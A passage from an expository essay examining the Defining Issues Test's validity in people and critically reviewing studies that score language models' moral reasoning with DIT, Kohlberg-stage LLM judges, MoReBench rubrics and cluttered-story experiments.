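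The rankings also reflect what people prefer, which may differ from what they understand. Narvaez and Bock describe a study of fundamentalist seminarians who scored low because they set aside postconventional arguments, which they understood, in favour of considerations closer to their religious beliefs. A high score may also be ambiguous, since a person can endorse a principle without being able to apply it well.

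### Seven kinds of evidence

Rest and his colleagues accepted that problems with interviews do not make a multiple-choice test valid. They proposed seven criteria for construct validity and reported the following results for the original test.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Differences between age and education groups | Education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores, in samples ranging from junior high school to PhD level |
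| Gains over time | Scores rose over ten years, including among people who did not attend college. In a dozen studies of 755 students, they rose by 0.80 standard deviations during college |
| Moral comprehension and related abilities | Correlations in the 0.60s with a test of moral comprehension |
| Response to moral education | Courses that discuss dilemmas raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations, against 0.09 in comparison groups |
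| Behaviour and professional decisions | 32 of 47 measures showed a significant link |
| Political attitudes | Correlations typically between 0.40 and 0.65 |
| Reliability | About 0.80, both for consistency between stories and for people who took the test twice |

They argue that moral judgment explains this combination better than any other trait does. *Alchemy and Beyond* gives a similar list but treats reliability separately. A larger analysis, *Stages of moral judgment development*, fitted a statistical model to 55,319 completed tests and found that the stages fell in roughly the order the theory predicts.

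Some figures in the table are much better evidence about moral reasoning than others. Anything people learn at school would satisfy the first criterion, and a vocabulary test would probably satisfy the second as well. The comprehension test is more relevant. People read a paragraph containing a moral argument and choose which of four sentences best captures it. Scores on this test correlated with the P score at 0.67 among 140 people ranging from junior high school to graduate school, but at only 0.34 among 96 people aged 25 to 28. Correlations usually shrink in a group whose members are alike, but the drop still suggests that much of the higher figure came from older and better-educated people doing better at both tests.

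The behavioural evidence is weaker. A third of the measures showed no significant link, and significant links can be small. In the ten-year study, the P score correlated at 0.32 with community involvement, so it accounted for about 10% of the variation. One of the three measures the researchers called prosocial was job prestige, which has little obvious connection with morality.

### Politics again

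Rest and his colleagues think the correlation between test scores and political attitudes supports the test, but Emler thinks it shows that the test measures political attitudes.

Their best reply comes from the 1999 study of 200 people. Respondents filled in a questionnaire about civil liberties, placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and answered questions about religious fundamentalism. The test predicted people's views on civil liberties more strongly than either their political position or their fundamentalism did. If it measured only politics, it should have added nothing to the prediction once the researchers took the other two into account.

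That rules out the simplest version of the charge, but one question on a five-point scale is a crude measure of politics. Two people who both call themselves moderate may disagree about abortion, free speech and the rights of the accused. The test could pick up such differences where the scale misses them, and they would look like an independent effect of moral judgment.

Rest's group also say that their idea of postconventional thinking is broad enough to include philosophers on the left and the right. It requires an appeal to ideals that people can share and debate, whatever those ideals are. Kohlberg's Stage 6, which he based on Rawls, is narrower. Radical opinions do not automatically earn points, because the test scores anti-establishment items separately. The famine story's question about whether private property lets the rich exploit the poor looks like one of these items.

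Rest's method for setting the top of the scale is harder to defend. According to the University of Alabama, specialists in political science and philosophy got the highest P scores, and Rest used them to anchor the upper end. These specialists also tended to reach the same verdicts. The university now offers a separate score, called "Humanitarian/Liberalism", that counts how often a respondent's verdicts match theirs. The P score itself ignores verdicts, but the specialists who anchored it apparently shared a recognisable outlook as well as a way of thinking.

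### Is it a test of verbal ability?

Researchers who study intelligence raised another challenge. The considerations are abstract sentences, and the postconventional ones tend to be the most abstract, so people with larger vocabularies might choose those simply because they can understand them. In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) examined whether the test provided any information beyond verbal ability and other standard measures of general intelligence. They concluded that it was "simply another way of measuring verbal ability".

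According to Rest and colleagues, the critics' evidence was that scores on the test did not correlate significantly with a selection of personality traits, especially after taking verbal ability into account. Rest's group replied that nobody had claimed the scores would correlate with such traits. Rest had reported in 1979 that most of about 150 correlations with personality measures were not significant. The group argued that a fair comparison would have to look at what the test is supposed to predict.

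They cited six earlier studies that had done this. After removing the influence of a standard aptitude test, the correlation was 0.51 with moral comprehension and 0.36 with political attitudes. In 1999, Stephen Thoma and colleagues reviewed more than 20 studies and concluded that scores on the test predict the things on Rest's list beyond what verbal ability, general intelligence or political attitudes alone can explain.

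Sanders and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too strong. If the test measured only verbal ability, a correlation of 0.36 with political attitudes should not have remained after controlling for general aptitude. The 0.51 correlation with the comprehension test is weaker evidence, because that test also asks people to read difficult moral prose, and a general aptitude test may not capture everything that makes someone good at that.

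Political attitudes provide the clearest evidence that the test measures more than verbal ability, but Emler would say that it is measuring politics. To answer both critics, researchers would need to carefully measure verbal ability and political outlook in the same people, then show that test scores still predicted something about how those people handle moral problems after accounting for both. The figures that Rest and colleagues give in these replies cover verbal ability and politics separately.

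The possibility that scores reflect verbal ability matters more for language models. In people, verbal ability varies with age, schooling and experience, so it is hard to separate from moral judgment. A model can have exceptional verbal ability without having grown up or lived among people.

### The gap between recognising and producing

A commonly quoted correlation between the Defining Issues Test and Kohlberg's interview is about 0.68. His interview correlates about as well with Gibbs's shorter production test, so switching from producing arguments to recognising them does not seem to change how people rank much more than changing the questions does. But a correlation measures only whether the same people tend to score high on both tests, so it could be just as high if everyone did much better on one of them.

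People seem to score higher when they only have to recognise good arguments. In *Does It Matter How One Assesses Moral Reasoning?* (2018), James Weber, who wrote the shorter guide to interview scoring, found significantly higher scores on a recognition task resembling Rest's test than on a task in which people had to formulate their own reasoning. He called the recognition scores "inflated".

That word implies that the lower score is right. Rest would say that the interview score is too low. Narvaez and Bock point out that the Defining Issues Test shows widespread postconventional thinking, while the interview shows little. However, the interview identifies the stages at which a person argues, whereas the Defining Issues Test's P score is a share of rankings. Random rankings would give a P score of at least 29. The college seniors' average of 33.7 is not much higher, so it is weak evidence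 that postconventional thinking is common among them, though the graduate students' 53.9 is much better evidence that it is common among graduate students.

Rest studied the gap in his 1973 dissertation, before he published the test. According to Narvaez and Bock, he gave people a typical argument from each of Kohlberg's stages. He tested comprehension by asking them to restate each argument in their own words, and preference by asking them to rate and rank the arguments by how convincing they were. He compared both results with the arguments the same people had produced in a Kohlberg interview.

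People who understood the arguments at one stage also understood those at every lower stage. They had more trouble the further an argument was above the stage they mainly used, but could often restate some arguments more advanced than those they usually produced. They tended to be most convinced by the most advanced arguments they could follow, including some they could hardly explain. Rest concluded that people first prefer a new stage's arguments, then understand them, and finally produce them without help.

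This supports Rest's view that an interview score can understate what someone understands. A person who can accurately restate a Stage 5 argument but never comes up with one understands more than a Stage 4 score indicates. But the study also gives Weber's side a reason for doubt, because if preference comes before comprehension, people can prefer an argument they do not yet understand. Participants found the restating task so tiresome that Rest dropped it and built the Defining Issues Test from the preference task alone. People taking the test therefore did not have to show that they understood the arguments they chose.

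The telephone example has the same difficulty. An experimenter can check whether someone has picked their old number, and a correct choice shows that they remember it. But a respondent who picks the question about social cooperation may understand it, or may have learned that educated people talk that way.

Narvaez and Gleason used a task between the two formats. They asked 37 undergraduates, 34 Lutheran seminarians and 16 graduate students in philosophy or political science to read stories and newspaper articles containing moral arguments, then recall them. The text gave participants some help, but they still had to find their own words, and a paraphrase was enough for credit. People with higher scores on the Defining Issues Test recalled more of the most advanced arguments, even after the researchers took age and educational experience into account. In an earlier study by Narvaez, high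 scorers also falsely recalled more advanced arguments that were not in the stories, which is hard to explain if they merely liked the sound of such arguments on a list.

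## What the two formats show about a model

A language model can take the Defining Issues Test in seconds. A researcher pastes in a story with its twelve considerations and scores the model's rankings, without an interviewer or a scoring manual. AI researchers began doing this within a year of ChatGPT's release.

### The first results

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, tested seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They used five of the six original stories, which they bought from the University of Alabama. They left out the sixth, about ending a dying patient's life, because most of the models didn't answer it, probably due to content filters. They also wrote four new stories. In one, Monica must decide whether to name her sick friend Aisha as first author of a paper, although Monica did most of the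 work. In another, a teacher called Rajesh can rent a room only if he hides from his vegetarian neighbours that he eats meat.

Each prompt contained a story, its twelve considerations and the test's usual three tasks, which were to give a verdict (which could be "can't decide"), rate the considerations and pick the top four. Models sometimes favour an option because of where it appears in a list, so the researchers used eight orderings of the considerations and all six orderings of the possible verdicts, making 48 prompts per story.

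Random ranking would give an average P score (the share of ranking points that goes to postconventional items) of 30.56. GPT-3 scored 29.84 and often picked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of content. GPT-4 scored 55.68, and the other five models fell in between. The researchers cite typical scores of 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. They conclude that GPT-4 shows postconventional moral reasoning at a graduate student's level.

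GPT-4's average combines very different scores. The model did exceptionally well on the story about closing a school newspaper and poorly on Rajesh's. Every model did badly on the stories about the escaped prisoner and the minority job applicant, and no model beat random ranking on two of the nine stories. All seven models gave the same verdict on the job applicant but still scored poorly on the considerations behind it.

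Unevenness alone would not disqualify a model, since people's reasoning also varies with the story. The comparison with graduate students has a more basic problem, because the human averages come from people who ranked considerations in the original stories, while GPT-4's average includes four new stories that had no human norms. Tanmay and colleagues sorted the considerations in those four into stages themselves.

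### Newer models and the revised test

P scores have not risen steadily as models have become more capable. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that it scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, compared with 55.68 and 49.44 for the older GPT-4. Random ranking gives about 30, so the simpler reading is that R1 had little preference for postconventional items. The paper instead places R1's moral reasoning between self-preservation and social convention, which a P score can't really show.

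GPT-4's Chinese score comes from earlier work, including *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), which gave models machine-translated versions of the test. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing on models, treats such drops in score when the language or prompt changes as a sign that models match the form of an answer instead of reasoning from principles. That may be right, but a model would also lose points if it read Chinese less well than English, and GPT-4's score of 49.44 is still far above chance.

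The revised test, the DIT2, has produced higher scores. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* reports results for seven models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on postconventional reasoning. For *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) gave the full test ten times to each of four chatbots in August 2025. The table shows each chatbot's average scores.

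| Chatbot | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | P score | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

All four P scores are above the 53.9 that Rest and colleagues found among graduate and professional students. They also varied little between runs. The standard deviation of Claude 4's P score across its ten runs was only 1.4 points. But Han and Chua used the same prompts every time, so this consistency doesn't show whether the scores would stay similar if the wording or order changed. Tanmay and colleagues, who did change the order, found considerable variation in every model.

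Claude 4.1 scored lower than Claude 4, which it replaced. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent adjustments during training may have lowered its score, though they have no direct evidence. If a small update can change a model's score by five points, the score may depend more on the developer's latest round of training than on anything like moral development.

### What a high score can mean

Researchers can interpret a person's P score because decades of findings link it to other traits, such as education and moral comprehension. Nobody has established the same links for models, so a chatbot that scores as high as a graduate student may share few of the other traits that accompany that score in people.

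A model may also have seen the test in training. Researchers keep using the Heinz dilemma, for example, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which scores models' free-text answers by stage, includes it among six classic dilemmas. The University of Alabama sells the full set of items instead of posting it online, which offers some protection, but journal articles quote many of the items along with their stages. Other tests carry the same risk. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' ethical competence and found that 66 used a fixed set of cases, which later models may have trained on.

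Training text could raise a model's score in at least two ways. A model might have memorised particular items and what researchers say about them. Or it might have learned Kohlberg's theory, which treats talk of rights and social cooperation as more mature than talk of jail. It could then pick out the postconventional items in a story it had never seen. Models do seem able to apply the theory. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) had models place their own decisions on Kohlberg's stages.

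New dilemmas can show whether a model has memorised the old ones. If a model scored 60 on the old stories and 35 on new ones of the same difficulty, memory would be the obvious explanation. The 2023 results do not show this pattern. The two stories on which every model did badly both come from the original test, and most models did well on one old story and one new one. This is decent evidence against simple memorisation, at least for those models. The models could still have relied on knowledge of the theory, and the results are not evidence against that, because the researchers wrote the new considerations to fit the same six stages.

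New dilemmas can also end up in training data once they are published. By 2025, another team was using Monica's and Rajesh's stories, along with Heinz, as examples of published cases that models may have trained on.

Reordering the options detects answers that depend on an item's position. It exposed GPT-3's bias towards odd-numbered positions, and it would expose a model that had memorised "item 8 first, item 10 second" from an answer key. It would not expose a model that had memorised the wording of the items, because that model could still find them in any order.

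The meaningless items should catch respondents drawn to lofty language. Neither Tanmay and colleagues nor Han and Chua report how their models ranked these items. In the DIT2 table, however, the first three scores in each row add up to exactly 100, which leaves no points for meaningless items. Either no chatbot ever put one in its top four, or Han and Chua left such items out of the total. Even if the chatbots avoided them, passing this check means less for a model than for a ninth grader, because a model can probably spot an odd phrase without following the moral argument.

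A better check for models would separate a stage's vocabulary from its thinking. Researchers could write some items that use Stage 5 words but are irrelevant to the case, and others that express a Stage 5 thought in a child's words, such as "Would everyone still say yes to this rule if they didn't know who would get sick?" A model that had learned only what principled talk sounds like should prefer the first kind. Picking the second kind would show that a model recognises the thought, but not that the thought guides its verdicts.

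### Why a written argument proves less

The alternative is to have the model write its own argument. Rest's 1973 study found that this task is harder for people. A boy in 1950s Chicago had few places to copy a Stage 5 argument from, so if he gave one and could defend it, he had probably done some thinking.

A model learns in a different order from a person. From the start of pretraining, it practises something close to producing other people's arguments, including those from every stage of moral development.

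To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of the people who have worked out a principle would state it in an interview, but only 3% of those who haven't. Hearing a person state it then makes the odds that they worked it out 20 times higher. Suppose also that a model would state the principle 95% of the time if it had worked it out and 90% of the time if it had only absorbed the wording. The same statement from the model raises the odds by only about 6%. The model's argument may be as good as the person's, but the model would probably have written it even if it had only absorbed the wording.

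People borrow arguments too. A student who has just read Rawls can repeat him without having thought much about justice. A few follow-up questions will usually reveal this, because the student will run out of borrowed material. A model has also been trained on the objections to Rawls and the replies to them, so it can keep answering from borrowed material for much longer.

For some models, recognising a good argument may be harder than producing one. GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs but ranked considerations no better than chance, and DeepSeek-R1 writes pages of reasoning but scored only 35. These results are weak evidence at best. GPT-3 struggled with the instructions as well as the moral questions, and Tanmay and colleagues got usable answers only after they reduced its task to giving a verdict and its top four considerations.

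All this applies to arguments about a case in which someone else has already picked out the relevant facts. The Heinz story contains almost nothing except those facts, so any competent writer can turn them into an argument. In real situations, a person usually has to notice which facts matter before arguing about them.

### Five dimensions, two experiments

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, built a test around that difference. They divide moral competence into five parts:

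- picking out the morally relevant features of a situation
- deciding how much each one matters
- giving reasons why it matters
- reaching an overall conclusion
- noticing what further information would help

Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and members of the public read a short story and answered a question on each part. They could list up to five features and had to divide 100 points among them according to importance.

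The first experiment used twelve stories from earlier papers, including Heinz, Monica and Rajesh. The researchers then recruited 590 people to compare pairs of answers and say which was better on each of the five parts. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a score for each source of answers, with the human answers set at zero. A score of 0.33, for example, means people would prefer the language model's answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

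The second experiment used twelve stories based on an unpublished collection. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded words and with the relevant facts mixed in among irrelevant ones. In one story, Carlos remembers a childhood trip to a store in Alabama on the second Friday of the month, when many people were buying fresh produce. His sister put a pack of gum in her pocket, and their mother paid for the other groceries. The story never uses the word "steal". In another, Nguyen must decide whether to follow his dying grandmother's request to switch off her life support. The reader also learns that she has blue hair and that the walls are white.

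This time the researchers added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 new people compared the answers. The table lists the models that scored significantly better or worse than the public.

| Part of moral competence | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
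| Weighing them | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Giving reasons | Better: GPT-4o | No difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | Better: Llama 3.3 | No difference |
| Noticing missing information | Better: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the public on anything. On the new ones, three of the six did worse at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the most. Judging by its scores for picking out what mattered, people would prefer its answer to the human one about 53% of the time on the published stories and 41% on the new ones. GPT-4o and o1 did better than the public on the published stories, but neither better nor worse on the new ones.

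Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because the people who write the test stories have already done the hardest part, which is picking out the morally relevant details.

### Does this test still separate models?

Fluency is less useful to a model that has to pick out the morally relevant facts itself. Any model can write a paragraph about respecting a dying woman's wishes, but it first has to choose those wishes over the colour of her hair. The results fit this account. The models did worse at picking out and weighing features, which a tidy story makes easy, but none did worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Those last two skills most resemble writing a justification, so judging the quality of a model's justification might have missed the problem. Checking which facts the model had left out would have been more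 useful.

However, the experiments don't show that the irrelevant details caused the change. It could also have come from other differences: the second set of stories was new to the models, its loaded words had been removed, and different people wrote and judged the answers. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it rewrote the stories and was also one of the models tested. In some stories, which details are irrelevant is also debatable. In one, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a home and sees thin children in worn clothes, who could be background or the most important part of the story.

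The comparison also favored humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each story but took the first answer each model gave. "Worse than humans" therefore sounds harsher than it should. This difference in selection can't easily explain the reversal, though, since the researchers chose the human answers in much the same way both times.

The smaller effects also call for caution, because each experiment compared six models with the public on five questions, and one or two of those 30 results could look significant by luck. DeepSeek's narrow loss may be one of them, but Claude's loss is too large to dismiss as luck.

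The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five parts. Perhaps ordinary people are good at this, especially when researchers pick their best answers. Or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise expert moral thinking, in which case their judgements of the models are less reliable too. Rest took the higher scores of more educated groups as evidence for his test, but there is no comparable evidence for this one.

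The six models are also old, and the results of a follow-up from the same group are much more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then gave the models the same cases with irrelevant details added, or after an unrelated story or chat. Software scored how closely the two lists matched in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match. Lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.61, while each model's lists for the clean and cluttered versions of a case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A tiny model from 2024 fell to around 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

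This suggests that clutter no longer affects leading models very much. However, the follow-up is an easier test in one important respect. To get clear examples, the researchers favoured cases that scored highest on a dictionary of moral words, whereas the 2025 experiment had removed such words. A model could find the important facts in many of the 2026 cases by looking for words like "betrayed". The follow-up also checks only whether a list stays the same, so a model could pass while leaving out the same important fact both times. Its results therefore don't overturn the earlier finding, but they do make that finding a poor guide to current models.

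Other production tests separate models to very different degrees. When Zhu and Lazar had models list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, small models did about as well as leading ones. When the models wrote their own analyses instead, three leading models covered 68% to 72% of the philosophers' points, and four small ones covered only 54% to 58%. Zhu and Lazar doubt that these open-ended scores measure moral reasoning well, even though they separate leading models from small ones. A good essay doesn't mention everything its author knows, and how much a model mentions depends partly on how its developer trained it to write. Many of the philosophers' scoring criteria were also less general than the benchmark's own rules required, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

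A fairer version of the 2025 experiment would give current models and people the same new stories in both a tidy and a cluttered form, with no loaded words in either. If a model did well on the tidy form but badly on the cluttered one, the clutter would be the only plausible reason.

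## Grading a model's explanations

Scoring written arguments by hand is slow, and a study of a dozen models can easily produce hundreds of them. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades text written by other models. The judge can assign each argument to one of Kohlberg's stages or check it against a list of points that experts think a good answer should include.

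### From an answer to a stage

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models the Heinz dilemma and five others, about a runaway trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They wrote three versions of each prompt: one asked for an answer directly, one told the model to reason step by step, and one told it to answer as a moral philosopher. Each model answered each version three times, producing more than 600 answers.

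An LLM judge read each answer and returned a stage, a confidence score and a short explanation. It graded the answer as a whole, whereas Kohlberg's scorers split an interview into separate judgments and looked up each one in a manual.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human figure given in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
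| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' answers. The wording of the request made little difference, with an average stage of 5.20 for direct questions and 5.61 for the philosopher role. Model size mattered only slightly, since the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17 and GPT-4o averaged 5.22.

Kasat and colleagues call their explanation "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that preference training teaches models to talk like people with mature moral reasoning, without the development that leads people to talk that way. They present this as a hypothesis and accept that the models' answers alone can't prove it.

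### Problems with the scoring

To show that the scoring was reliable, the paper compares the average stages given by three judges: GPT-4 (5.42), Claude Sonnet (5.47) and Llama-3 (5.35). But judges can have similar averages and still disagree about individual answers. If one judge gives Stage 5 to the first five of ten answers and Stage 6 to the rest, and another does the opposite, both average 5.5 even though they disagree about every answer.

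The figures can't even be based on the scores for individual answers. If a judge gives only whole-number stages and the scores average 5.42, the standard deviation must be at least 0.49, but the paper lists 0.31 for that judge. The researchers probably averaged groups of answers first, which would hide still more disagreement.

No human scored any of the answers. Kohlberg's early scorers gave teenagers too much credit for talking about principles, and an LLM judge could easily make the same mistake. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their judges also went through preference training and may respond to the same rhetoric.

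There is some evidence that the judges' grades depend on how an answer is written. Semantic density, roughly how much content an answer packs into its words, correlated with stage at 0.61. Models below a certain density rarely produced Stage 6 answers, while models above it did so more than 40% of the time. Advanced arguments may need dense prose, or the judges may have mistaken density for better reasoning. One of the paper's analyses also reports a correlation of 0.55 between stage and sentence complexity, but another finds no significant correlation. Having the judges grade the same arguments rewritten in plain words would help show whether the wording affected their grades.

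Other figures conflict too. The table shows 14% of answers below Stage 5, but a later chart shows Stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each, and none at lower stages. That is less than 2% of all answers. The paper also measures how far each model's distribution is from the human one, with 0 meaning identical. One chart gives values from about 0.20 to 0.76, while another shows every model above 0.60.

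The human figures are the least reliable part. The paper cites the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and didn't assign anyone to a stage. It also refers to the wider literature on moral development without identifying the studies the numbers came from. The table lists 5% of people at Stage 6, although Kohlberg's twenty-year study found nobody at that stage.

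The exact percentages are unreliable, but the broad finding that models' explanations are mostly about rights and principles probably still holds, since only very large errors could turn 86% into anything like the human pattern.

### The same stage for every dilemma

Kasat and colleagues also found that models stayed at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma. The average stage across models ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley dilemma. They report a consistency score above 0.90 for every model, although they call DeepSeek V3.1's score notably low in the description of one chart. In their view, a system that gives identical outputs to different problems isn't reasoning about those problems.

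But two answers at the same stage can be very different. Someone might argue from the patient's right to know in the doctor's case and from the value of life in Heinz's, and a scorer might put both arguments at Stage 5. The models' choices also varied with the dilemma, so something in the stories clearly affected them. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, nearly all followed it in the doctor's case, and they were divided over Heinz and the lifeboat.

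Kohlberg's theory predicts steadiness in people, and it counted in the theory's favour when his team found it in the twenty-year study. People vary more than the theory suggests, so the models' steadiness may well be unusual. But if steadiness is evidence of reasoning in a person, it can't also be evidence against reasoning in a model.

### Comparing a model with a growing child

Kasat and colleagues expected that, if models really developed moral reasoning, larger models would score higher and the scores would approach the Stage 4 pattern that the researchers attribute to most adults. This expectation treats a small model as a younger version of a large one, but each has finished its own training on text written mostly by adults. There is no obvious reason for the smaller one to talk about punishment like a ten-year-old.

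A fairer way to look for development would be to test one model at many points during its training. Even then, an unusual order of learning wouldn't prove that the model had failed to learn, since a pocket calculator adds correctly without having learned arithmetic the way children do. Matching the human pattern would also prove little, because a model that gave Stage 4 answers half the time might just be reproducing the mix of arguments in its training text.

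Stage scores are informative about people partly because they separate children from adults. The averages for these 13 models span a single stage, from 5.00 to 6.00, and a model small enough to run on a laptop scores about the same as GPT-4o. All the models get nearly full marks, so the test is little help in telling which of them reason well.

The claim that preference training caused the high scores also needs better evidence. Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which they say had less moral training and scored lower. But their table gives it an average of 5.33, which is higher than GPT-4o's average and the 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size from the same company. A direct test would score the same model before and after preference training.

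They also admit that their argument may be circular. Kohlberg's highest stages describe much the same talk that raters reward, so a model trained to please raters would score highly whether or not it reasoned.

### Grading against an expert's checklist

Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to focus less on whether a model's verdicts are correct and more on the quality of its reasoning. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *MoReBench* without using stages. Zhu and Lazar took their dilemmas from this benchmark.

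It has 1,000 scenarios, averaging 195 words. In some, the model advises a person, for example someone whose friend has cooked them an unappetising meal as a gesture of affection. In others, the model has to act, for example by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates. For each scenario, one expert wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria for judging an answer, and another reviewed it. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, each with a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful).

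An LLM judge reads the model's text and decides whether it meets each criterion. A text scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse.

An invented rubric for the unappetising meal might have four criteria: noticing the friend's kind intention (+3), considering whether a white lie could backfire (+2), suggesting a tactful way to decline (+1) and recommending that the guest humiliate the friend (−3). A text that notices the kind intention (3 points), suggests a tactful way to decline (1 point) and doesn't recommend humiliation (3 points), but never mentions the white lie, earns 7 of the 9 available points, or about 78 out of 100.

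Chiu and colleagues focus on models' chains of thought rather than their final answers. The table gives the results for 14 models from the June 2026 revision.

| What the criteria reward | Share of all criteria | Average satisfied | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 39% | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
| Weighing them against each other logically | 24% | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
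| Helping to find a way through the dilemma | 16% | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 13% | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

The models did much better at avoiding harm than at weighing considerations. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to developers' emphasis on safety. But part of the gap may come from how the benchmark is scored, because a text can satisfy a negative criterion by saying nothing, as in the example of humiliating the friend.

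### Checking the judge against experts

Chiu and colleagues tested their judge much more thoroughly than Kasat and colleagues did. Two experts independently graded three models' answers to a sample of 100 scenarios. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then picked one expert's decisions at random as the correct answers and compared each candidate judge's decisions with these 7,176.

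They compared judges by F1 score, which penalises both marking a criterion as met when it isn't and marking it as unmet when it is. They calculated this score separately for each of the three models and for the advising and acting scenarios, and ranked each judge by its worst result. GPT-5 came first with 77.5 out of 100. They used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120b because it scored 76.3 and cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5.

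A score of 76 means the judge's verdicts on individual criteria often differ from an expert's. Random mistakes should largely cancel out over thousands of criteria, but systematic ones would not, such as giving credit whenever a text used the same words as a criterion.

The judge was also one of the models under test, so it could have scored its own writing too highly. When Zhu and Lazar used the same judge to rescore models' final answers, it gave its own answers 70.2, close to the average of 70.9 for 13 other models. That is mildly reassuring, though its score for itself could still be too high if its answers were really worse than average.

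### Length and spelled-out points

Longer texts are more likely to mention whatever the experts listed. Chiu and colleagues tested five model families at several sizes, and in three of them the smallest model scored highest. The researchers suggest that small models write out steps that larger models take without writing them down.

They therefore also report a score corrected for length, which is the ordinary score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length in characters. This halves the score of a model that averages 2,000 characters. With this correction, the largest model comes first in four of the five families. The choice of 1,000 characters is arbitrary, and the formula would double the score of a model that averaged 500. If the ranking of models depends this much on how researchers adjust for length, it is poor evidence about which model reasons best.

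A model's score also depends on which text the judge reads. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chains of thought satisfied only 26.9% of the criteria for logical weighing, the lowest figure of any model. Yet the model ranked first of 13 when Zhu and Lazar rescored final answers. One likely reason is that developers of closed models, including Google, often release only a summary of the chain of thought. A point missing from the summary may have been in the original, and a point missing from both may still have affected the answer.

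Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the scenarios, and it scored 0.53 on average, where 1 is perfect. Other experts argued for the opposite conclusions in the same scenarios and scored 0.55. The difference was not significant, which is good evidence that the rubrics don't favour one verdict. The low scores also mean that a model can miss many of the criteria and still write something a philosopher would consider good.

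Zhu and Lazar's rewording of the criteria raised models' scores by 18.4 points, which shows how much the wording matters. They had GPT-5.4 check the criteria for the 500 public scenarios, and it flagged 44% as too specific, often because they required two things at once or a particular way of making a point. GPT-5.4 then proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed.

Both of those models were also being scored, but the other models gained about as much, so favouritism is unlikely. The new wording creates a different problem, because Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, now scores almost as high as GPT-5.4 (89.0 compared with 89.9). Reasonable answers lose marks for leaving something out when the criteria are strict, but almost any competent answer passes when they are general.

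Chiu and colleagues also wrote 150 examples that each require reasoning within one of five moral theories. Models averaged 65.9% on Immanuel Kant's theory of duty and 64.8% on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce. Someone who can write both kinds of analysis when asked has shown skill with both theories, but the analyses don't show which theory, if either, guides that person's own verdicts.

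### When people do the grading

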